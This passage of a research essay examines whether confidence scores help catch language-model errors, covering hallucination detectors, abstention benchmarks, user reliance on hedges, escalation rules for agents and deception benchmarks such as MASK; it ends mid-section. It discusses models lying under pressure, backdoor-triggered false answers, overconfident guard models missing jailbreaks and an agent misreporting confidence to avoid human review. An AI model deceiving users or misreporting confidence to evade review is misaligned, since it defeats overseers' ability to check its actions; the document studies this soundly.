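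We could learn whether companies would improve calibration without safety funding by seeing what they do with a training method that makes a model's confidence more reliable but lowers its user ratings or benchmark scores, because the model admits doubt more often. If companies adopted the method anyway, and outsiders found steady gains on private test questions about tasks no customer pays for, safety funding would add little. If companies dropped it, or improved calibration only on tasks that customers pay for, someone else would need to fund the rest of the work.

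## Whether confidence scores stop people relying on false statements

Because a confidence score doesn't correct a false statement, it prevents harm only if the statement gets a low score, the user notices the score, and the user then checks the answer or disregards it. Suppose 70% of a model's errors get a low score, users notice 80% of those warnings, and they act on 80% of the ones they notice. Users would then catch only about 45% of the errors (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each step works most of the time.

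### How many errors get a low score

The best-known evidence on detection comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper that measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question across 30 combinations of model and task. The models had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the tasks included trivia, biology, real Google queries and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a similar calculation that ignored meaning, 0.698 for the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a probe.

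The probe was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and it did worse when those answers came from a different set of questions than the ones it was tested on. Semantic entropy needs no marked answers, which helps when users ask about things nobody anticipated. But it raises false alarms. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

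Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had no extensive biographies online. Software split the texts into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Variation among those answers was a better sign of a false claim than GPT-4's estimate of whether the claim was likely to be true.

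An operator can't work out from an AUROC of 0.79 alone how many errors a score would catch, because that also depends on how many false alarms users will put up with. A rough estimate is possible if the scores for right answers and for wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width. The table gives these estimates for 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The last column is for a stronger detector with an AUROC of 0.90.

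| Right answers wrongly flagged (of 900) | Errors caught at AUROC 0.79 (of 100) | Errors caught at AUROC 0.90 (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | 30 |
| 90 | 44 | 70 |
| 240 | 70 | 88 |

The top row is close to the strict standard that Chen and colleagues want. At that setting, even the stronger detector would miss nine in ten errors. It catches many more if the user accepts false alarms on one in ten correct answers.

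Detectors can reach an AUROC of 0.90, at least for some kinds of error. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. On Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, their probes reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. However, the probes need labelled examples, and the main advantage of semantic entropy is that it doesn't.

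### Confident errors and unfamiliar questions

The bell curves make methods based on repeated answers look better than they are. If a model repeats a fifth of its errors in every sample, a threshold can catch more than 80 of the 100 errors only by flagging every answer on which the samples agree.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted language models to express their confidence in words. On average, 47% of the responses the models marked as confident were wrong. Models have become more accurate since then, so this figure may not reflect how often stated confidence fails now, but it shows how badly it can fail.

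Real users also ask vaguer questions than researchers do. In the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, the best score of any method fell from 0.644 out of 1 on clear questions to 0.426 on a mixture that also included vague questions and questions with several good answers. The method that came first on clear questions came tenth on the mixture, so a benchmark of only clear questions can lead an operator to choose a method that does poorly on vaguer ones.

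Probes have a related problem that could get worse as models improve. A probe learns to detect uncertainty from cases where the model was wrong, but strong models get most existing test questions right. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) argue in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that a probe trained only on easy questions may overstate confidence on hard ones because its training data contains almost no failures. Writing harder questions is expensive. Hager and colleagues put the cost of GPQA, a set of 398 graduate-level science questions, at about $120,000.

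Hager and colleagues deliberately make a copy of the model worse so that it makes mistakes a probe can learn from. In one version, they train the copy in reverse on easy science questions, which makes it less able to answer them. In the other, they randomly disable parts of the network while it answers. Because the copy gets questions with known answers wrong, the probe can learn which internal patterns accompany mistakes. They then attach the probe to the original model. This works only if the copy remains similar enough to the original that the same patterns accompany mistakes in both.

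The tests used three open models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained this way were notably better calibrated than ordinary probes on hard questions and did almost as well on easy ones. This is encouraging, but all the questions were multiple-choice, and the hard ones were about science and related fields. Artificial ignorance may also not resemble the state of a model that has confidently learned something false.

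### Models that decline to answer

If a model declines to answer when it is unsure, the user doesn't have to notice or interpret a score. *AA-Omniscience*, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests whether models do this with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

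When the test was new, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only two others scored above zero, so nearly all the models gave more wrong answers than right ones. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, and at the start of November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led that version with 54.

Models with similar net scores can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. The figures in the table are calculated from the published ones and rounded to whole numbers. The GPT-5.5 results are from Artificial Analysis in April 2026 and use the older set of questions.

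| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong per 100 answers clearly right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7 |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than any other model, but also more than four times as many wrong ones as Carbon. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, was 69%, against 11% for Carbon. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) likewise found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate models, while three Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

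Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 is ahead. Carbon overtakes it once the penalty is about half the value of a right answer. In medicine or law, an error might do nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, and a model should then answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

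The hallucination rate is misleading by itself, because a model can get a low one by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 4%. Argon was outside the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right.

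Developers' own tests give similar results. Anthropic tests its models on difficult factual questions, without web search, in an internal test called 100Q-Hard. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model got 60.1% right, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. Wrong answers therefore made up about two-thirds of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The model knew much more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which got 41% right, but it still usually guessed when it didn't know.

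Abstention has improved a lot in the best case, but not in every leading model. The rankings also feature expensive models, often at their highest settings, while many people use free ones. In late October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower rates than August's model. OpenAI showed the size of the change in error rates only in a chart. The model's score on a hard set of health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100.

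### What users do with expressed doubt

Chatbot users mostly judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The model's internal confidence was also better than people's judgments at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

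Part of this gap came from the wording of the explanations. When the researchers changed them to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to its real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the model contained information about its accuracy that its usual answers left out. The result also makes the Luna update harder to judge. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter on average, which might reduce misplaced trust, but they came from a model that made more errors.

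The wording of a hedge also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Some of its answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", and others with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but". The first-person hedge made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

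An exploratory analysis suggested that the gain came from people relying less on wrong answers. Some still relied on them despite the warning. The experiment is reasonably good evidence that the last two steps can work, since it measured what people answered as well as what they thought. But its participants had a specific task and answered a short series of questions. Someone who sees "I'm not sure" every day for months may stop reading it, especially if most of the hedged answers turn out to be right.

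Besides hedging, other features of an answer affect how much people rely on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 308 people that varied whether a model's answer included an explanation and links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Unlike a confidence score, a source helps by giving the reader something to check.

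Plain statements, with no marker of confidence or doubt, may be the hardest case. Zhou and colleagues found in experiments that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. If users take an unhedged sentence as confident, a model has to express doubt whenever it is unsure, because users get no warning of an error that is stated plainly.

### When a better score makes things worse

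Users who learn that a system flags its doubtful answers may stop checking the others, some of which are wrong. In a set of 1,000 answers, the detector with an AUROC of 0.90 from the earlier table flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. Of the 840 answers without a flag, 30 are wrong. Checking unflagged answers less often is sensible, because about 3.6% of them are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

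Suppose that a check always exposes an error, and that users believe every false answer they don't check. The effect of adding the score is then

Change in false answers believed = 30 × (fall in checking of unflagged answers) − 70 × (rise in checking of flagged answers)

Total harm rises when the first term is larger than the second. The table gives four cases.

| Checked before | Flagged answers checked after | Unflagged answers checked after | False answers believed before | False answers believed after |
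|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 50 | 30 |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 50 | 55 |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 100% | 50% | 20 | 15 |

The first user was fairly careless and benefits from the score, even though they no longer check unflagged answers. The second user mostly ignores the flags but still takes their absence as reassurance, and ends up worse off. The third user was careful before and now believes 50% more false answers. If users check every flagged answer and no others, the score harms only those who used to check more than 70% of answers. These are likely to be people for whom errors matter most, such as doctors and lawyers.

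A careful user can avoid this without giving up all the time saved. Checking the 160 flagged answers and a third of the others takes 440 checks, compared with 800 for checking 80% of all answers, and either way the user believes 20 false answers. The score therefore helps such a user decide which answers to check, provided that they still check some of the unflagged ones.

Two things could make the balance worse than the table shows. Unflagged errors may do more harm than flagged ones because they look the most convincing. For the first user, the score does net harm if an unflagged error is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a flagged one. People may also use a system more once it seems safer. With the score, the first user believes 30 false answers per 1,000 instead of 50, but the total still rises if use grows by more than two-thirds.

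Research on news headlines provides good evidence for this kind of backfire. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed headlines to 5,271 people and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But people who saw the warnings rated the headlines without one as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did. Chatbot answers differ from headlines, and the effect may be smaller where users know that the system flags only what it doubts. I still expect it to appear, because users can make the same inference, that a statement without a warning is more likely to be true, and that inference is partly correct.

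Pennycook and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared, and even slightly reversed, when they marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because a missing label no longer suggested that someone had checked the headline. A chatbot could likewise mark the claims that software has matched to a source, so that users read unmarked claims as unchecked. Abstention also works fairly well when users are careless. On the Artificial Analysis questions, someone who believed everything Gemini 4 Carbon answered would accept about 5 false answers per 100 questions. A user of GPT-5.5 would have to check about 88% of its answers to accept as few.

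## Whether confidence can decide when a human should step in

A company whose AI agents take thousands of actions a day can't have people check most of them, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. A simple rule uses the agent's confidence, the damage a mistake would do and the cost of a check.

### The escalation rule

Let p be the probability that an action is right and L the loss if it is wrong. If nobody checks the action, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If a reviewer checks it and catches any mistake, the only cost is c, the price of the reviewer's time. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

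(1 − p) × L > c

The action should go ahead without a human check only if p is at least 1 − c/L. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer.

If a mistaken payment costs $10,000 and a review costs $50, a human should review any payment the agent is less than 99.5% sure of. At 98%, the expected loss is $200, which is more than the review costs. If the agent wrongly reports 99.9%, the expected loss appears to be $10 and the payment goes through without review. Over 1,000 such payments, the company saves $50,000 on reviews and loses about $200,000 to mistakes.

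Underconfidence wastes reviewers' attention. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time but reports 98%, reviewers check 1,000 payments to find one mistake, and the company spends $50,000 to save $10,000. Reviewers who almost never find anything may also stop looking closely, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If they catch only a fraction r of the mistakes, a review is worthwhile when (1 − p) × r × L > c, where p is the probability that the payment is right, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of a review. With r at 0.2, reviewing a payment that really has a 98% chance of being right saves $40 on average, less than the $50 the review costs.

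The rule doesn't simply pick the actions the agent is least sure about:

| Action | Confidence | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Review for $50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | 70% | $20 | $6 | no |
| Reformat a report | 90% | $100 | $10 | no |
| Pay an invoice | 98% | $10,000 | $200 | yes |
| Delete old backups | 99.9% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | yes |

The agent is most confident about deleting the backups, which is also the action that most needs a check. The confidence threshold for that action is 99.995%. A company would need tens of thousands of checked deletions to know whether its agent's confidence was accurate at that level, so it makes more sense to review every deletion.

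A random audit can show whether the agent's confidence in the payments is accurate. Suppose the company checks 200 payments that the agent rated at 99.9%. If such payments have only a 98% chance of being right, the company should find about four mistakes, and the chance of finding none is below 2%. If 99.9% is accurate, the chance of finding none is about 82%. The audit costs $10,000, the same as one mistaken payment.

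### Learning to defer

Reviewers make mistakes too, sometimes on the same cases as the model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied systems that hand some cases to a human expert, who then decides alone. If only accuracy matters, the system should defer when the model's probability for its best answer is no higher than the expert's chance of being right. With costs included, and h as the expert's chance of being right, the system should defer when

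(h − p) × L > c

For the payment with a 98% chance of being right, an expert who is right 99% of the time saves $100 on average and is worth the $50. An expert who is right 98.3% of the time saves only $30, which is less than the $50.

The system therefore has to learn where the expert is reliable as well as where the model is. Mozannar and Sontag train it on the expert's past decisions and add "defer" to the classifier's possible answers. In training, the classifier gets credit for the right label and also for "defer" whenever the expert got that case right. This lets it concentrate on the cases where the expert struggles.

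One test of the method used small photographs in ten categories and a simulated human who made the same kinds of mistakes as a crowd of real people. The human alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system 96.3%. The model classified about 52% of the photographs itself, getting 99.2% of them right, and passed the rest to the human. These figures imply that the human was right on only about 93% of those, presumably because many of them were hard for people as well. An operator who assumes that reviewers are as accurate on escalated cases as they are on average will therefore overestimate them.

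A simpler system that estimated the model's and the human's confidence separately and then compared them reached 95.1%, no better than the human alone. With unlimited data it would also find the best rule, but it uses limited data less efficiently.

Escalation can also make a system less fair. In a test on offensive tweets, the classifier's false positive rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated moderator, the gap was 0.03. When a simpler system chose which tweets the moderator saw, the gap for the classifier and moderator combined rose to 0.449.

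### Robots that ask for help

An agent can also ask the person who gave the instruction. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for robots whose plans come from a language model. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which one. KnowNo works as follows:

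1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction. A person marks the right option in 400 example scenarios. For a success target of 85%, KnowNo sets the threshold so that the right option passes it in slightly more than 85% of them. The robot will then complete at least 85% of new tasks of the same kind, unless the 400 examples were an unlucky draw, which has at most a 1% chance of happening.

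This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the robot then has to ask more often. In kitchen scenarios with an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with a version of Google's PaLM 2. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options on the list, it asked 86% of the time.

In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked in 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so someone had to be available nearly every time. A simpler method that treated the model's probabilities as accurate, set to the same error level, asked in 87% of steps.

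The guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot perceives the objects correctly and can carry out its plan. Unlike the escalation rule, it treats every failure equally regardless of the damage, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a toy egg in the wrong place.

### Agents that take many steps

Software agents built on language models may take dozens of steps without a person watching. If each of 50 steps had an independent 98% chance of being right, and the agent could not fix mistakes, it would complete the task 36% of the time.

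Steps are rarely independent, however, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows why this matters with a two-step example. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent gives each a confidence of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. If both steps succeed when a coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails on the same flip, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both cases, so good calibration on single steps doesn't give an operator a reliable figure for the whole task.

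*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also tested agents on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. At each step the agent stated how likely it was to complete the task.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Stated confidence minus actual success, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Stated confidence minus actual success, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |
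| Discrimination (AUROC) of stated confidence | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) of the step number alone | 0.755 | 0.768 |

The figures for late steps cover only unfinished tasks, most of which failed. An agent that is still working at step 45 will probably fail, but these agents' confidence didn't fall enough to show it. Llama's confidence was worse than chance at predicting success, because it tended to be higher on tasks that failed. An operator would have done better to decide when to step in by how long the agent had been working, as in Plaut and colleagues' video-game experiments.

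Whether stated confidence identifies failures better than the step number depends on the task and the model. Confidence did better when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions that required several searches, although the model was overconfident at every step. An operator therefore has to test whether a confidence score outperforms the step number on its own tasks.

Timing is another difficulty. In the ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both agents were about 85% confident in that step. Judging by the study's averages, this was close to Llama's usual confidence, so it gave no warning of Llama's mistake. The agents got back to where they had been before the mistake in about 60% of these runs, but completed the task in 10% or fewer because they had used up too many steps.

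Even an accurate warning doesn't show that a human can help. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues that the operator should estimate what an intervention would gain:

Gain from stepping in = (chance of failure if the agent continues − chance of failure if a human steps in) × L

Two agents might each have a 60% chance of failing at a task where failure costs $1,000. One has drafted an email to the wrong client but not sent it, and a human could cut the risk to 5%, an expected saving of $550. The other has already sent the email, and a human could cut the risk only to 58%, an expected saving of $20. If a review costs $50, only the first case is worth escalating, even though both agents have the same risk of failure. For a single decision and a perfect reviewer, who would remove all the risk, comparing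 the saving with the cost of review gives the same result as comparing the expected cost of failure with the cost of review.

### When deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence from millions of real interactions with the company's models, including through its programming agent, Claude Code. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. A summary posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, reports that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

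These figures show that agents stop to ask, but judging whether they stop at the right moments would require knowing how often Claude carried on when it should have asked. Many of the stops had little to do with a risk of error. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* lists the most common reasons as offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying vague requests (13%). A programmer may welcome a choice even when both approaches would work.

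### Whether the monitor knows when it is unsure

The first reviewer is often another AI model. Companies use guard models to screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and researchers use language models as judges to grade other models' work. An operator can apply the escalation rule to these models' verdicts too, but only if the models' confidence is accurate.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident and were badly calibrated on jailbreak prompts. This seriously weakens escalation, because a guard that is confident a jailbreak is harmless won't pass it to a human. Simple corrections to the guards' confidence helped, but an attacker can keep looking for prompts the corrections don't cover.

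*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that LLM judges are overconfident as well. It trains a probe on a judge's internal activations, using the Brier score, to estimate how likely each verdict is to be right. The probe needs so little compute that an operator could run it on every verdict and send only the doubtful ones to a person or a more compute-intensive judge.

Researchers often don't check the reliability of the automated judges they use to decide which answers are right. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 relied on such a judge, but only 14 of those compared it with humans. Much of the evidence on whether confidence scores detect errors therefore depends on judges whose own errors nobody has measured.

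If researchers do measure a judge's error rates, they can correct an average score. For example, a judge might approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, the judge approves 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of its answers. Someone who knows the error rates can work backwards:

True accuracy = (0.66 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how to correct this bias in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, with confidence intervals that also reflect uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Adding more verdicts from a poor judge doesn't remove that uncertainty. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, started with 200 human-labelled examples. Adding 5,000 automated verdicts narrowed the confidence interval only from 0.094 to 0.080.

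The correction applies to the average, so an operator can't use it to decide which verdicts to doubt. For individual cases, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a judge that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. The threshold comes from human-labeled examples and keeps the rate of wrong verdicts below a chosen limit if new cases resemble those examples. The method excludes the remaining cases from automated evaluation, and the paper doesn't test what happens when people review them.

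It is uncertain how well such methods work outside the tasks used to tune them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that several earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Shen's corrections for small chat models differed greatly between science questions and questions about common misconceptions, which is a reason for caution. In medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) says it is unclear whether an automated judge can recognise when it has too little basis for a verdict.

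### Harm done with justified confidence

Even with perfect calibration, the escalation rule catches only the kind of failure that p measures. An agent's confidence is usually about whether it will complete the task, and a harmful task can be easy to complete. If a thief tells an agent to transfer $10,000 out of someone else's account, the agent may be right to be 99.99% sure that the transfer will go through. The rule gives an expected loss of $1, so nobody reviews the transfer, and the account holder loses $10,000. The same happens if the agent makes the transfer for a bad goal of its own.

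If p measures only whether the task will succeed, a human will see fewer of an agent's harmful actions as the agent becomes more competent. If the operator redefined p as the probability that the action is acceptable to the people it affects, the rule could flag the theft. But an agent with a bad goal, like the AI programmer with the hidden vulnerability, could misreport p. The estimate would therefore have to come from a separate monitor, which may be overconfident.

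## Why detecting error is not the same as detecting dishonesty

A false statement can be a mistake or a lie, and confidence scores are designed to find mistakes. Suppose a used-car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a car has had only one owner. The statement may be true or false, and the chatbot may or may not believe it, which gives four cases:

| | The car had one owner | The car had several owners |
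|---|---|---|
| Chatbot believes it had one | honest truth | honest mistake |
| Chatbot believes it had several | accidental truth | lie |

In the accidental truth case, the chatbot means to mislead the customer but has the wrong information. The customer is not harmed this time but probably will be once the chatbot's information improves.

The next table shows what three checks would find if the chatbot had firm beliefs and always gave the customer the same answer. The last row covers a chatbot with no settled belief.

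| Case | Ten repeated answers | Chatbot's frank estimate that the car had one owner | Vehicle records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest truth | all agree | high | one owner |
| Honest mistake | all agree | high | several owners |
| Accidental truth | all agree | low | one owner |
| Lie | all agree | low | several owners |
| No settled belief | differ | medium | either |

The answers differ only when the chatbot has no settled belief, so a method such as semantic entropy can't tell the other four cases apart. A frank estimate from the chatbot identifies the two cases where it doesn't believe what it says, but not the honest mistake, and a dishonest chatbot may not be frank. Checking the records reveals both false statements, but not which one is a lie.

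A model that is 60% sure of a wrong answer will sometimes give a different one, so confidence scores catch many mistakes. They do much worse on firm misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, which is full of such misconceptions, and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

### When there is no settled belief

Suppose the chatbot has no information about the car, and its repeated answers split 4–3–3 between one, two and three owners. It neither believes nor disbelieves that the car had one owner. If it flatly says "one owner", it misstates how sure it is, even though it contradicts no belief. Calibration is part of honesty here because the chatbot can be honest only about its degree of confidence.

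Language models often misstate their confidence in this way. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities on the same questions. Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of belief, but *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in models' activations. The activations contained well-calibrated information about accuracy, while stated confidence followed a separate direction, almost at right angles to it. Steering stated confidence to match the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error.

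*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) counts it as deception when a model doesn't mention its doubts or expresses whatever confidence users want to hear. This is a broad use of the word. A model that overstates its confidence out of habit is more like a careless speaker than a liar, so a gap between its internal and stated confidence is not by itself evidence of a hidden aim.

### Why honesty alone may be the wrong standard

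Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 that forbidding AI systems to say what they don't believe leaves a loophole, which they call "strategic delusion". Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for selling cars and penalises it for contradicting its beliefs. The chatbot can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that every car has had only one owner. Its false claims are then honest mistakes, but they mislead customers just as often as lies would. A confidence score won't reveal the problem, because the chatbot is confident that the claims are true.

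They give two other reasons. A developer could build a system so hard to interpret that nobody can tell what it believes. A system with many parts could also mislead people even though no part contradicts its own beliefs, just as a company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that colleagues know is false.

Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Uncertainty quantification can help apply this standard by estimating how likely a statement was to be false, given the information available. Nobody has to establish what the system believes. Even a claim that is more than 50% likely to be true could violate the standard if the system makes it with far more confidence than is justified.

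A dealer can still mislead a customer with carefully chosen true statements. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would consider the earlier statement misleading. A truthful system would have to answer correctly.

Evans and colleagues' argument is convincing for claims that people can check, such as the number of owners. It is less helpful to safety researchers who want to know whether a system that has told the truth so far is hiding a bad goal. Those researchers need evidence about what the system believes and intends. Evans and colleagues themselves think that certifying honesty could be one part of a wider standard.

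### Measuring lies under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* tests for lies by first finding out what a model believes. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
2. They ask the model about it three times in a neutral way. If the answer is yes or no, they also ask two indirect questions. If the replies are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
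3. They put the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, for example in writing a press statement.
4. A second language model works out which answer each reply implies, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the model's belief is a lie, and a belief that contradicts the known answer is an inaccuracy.

The test has about 1,500 examples. Of ten prominent models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. Human checks agreed with the automated verdicts 86% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier answers, its response matched the verdict in 84% of cases.

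Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a Spearman correlation of 87%), while honesty tended to fall (−60%). Part of the fall may come from how honesty is scored. The score is 100% minus the lie rate, and a model with no consistent belief can't lie under the test's definition. Smaller models fail the consistency checks more often, so some may look honest only because they lack stable beliefs. Still, the results give no sign that larger models become more honest on their own.

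*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) put 334 of these questions to newer models, with a neutral instruction that didn't ask for false answers. An automated judge flagged deception in 27% of answers from Qwen3-32B, 22% from GLM-4.7-Flash and 8% from GPT-OSS-20B. The judge used a different definition of deception, so these rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, but they show that models still deceive under pressure.

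### Whether lies look certain or doubtful

A liar usually knows the truth, so it might be more certain than someone guessing honestly. But making something up might also make a model's choice of words less predictable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether deception raises entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. On one dataset, entropy was higher for deceptive answers in the two smaller models and lower in the two larger ones. On questions from MASK, the direction also changed with model size, but in a different pattern. Removing everything related to entropy from the activations barely affected how well a probe detected deception.

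The evidence shows that a model's uncertainty can be low both when it deceives and when it honestly admits ignorance, but not that lies reliably come with either low or high uncertainty. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-trained "I don't know" has low entropy, just like a confidently stated fact. As models get better at admitting ignorance, entropy becomes less useful for spotting dishonesty.

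Asking a model outright whether its answer is true works much better, at least when the model has no reason to hide the truth. Asad and colleagues had models rate how likely each answer was to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B for wrong answers to a set of ethical dilemmas, its correctness rating fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its rating for defending the answers fell less. Low correctness ratings detected deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the instructions asked for falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when they didn't.

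The two ratings are easy to confuse unless the operator asks for both. In 78% of paired comparisons, people said they would be more likely to follow the deceptive answer that the model had rated easier to defend. If an operator asks only "How confident are you?", the reply may describe how well the model can argue for the answer.

Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when a prompt contained a trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers. The ratings alone can't show whether the models were lying about their beliefs as well or whether the training had left them with no contrary belief when they answered.

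### Probes for deception

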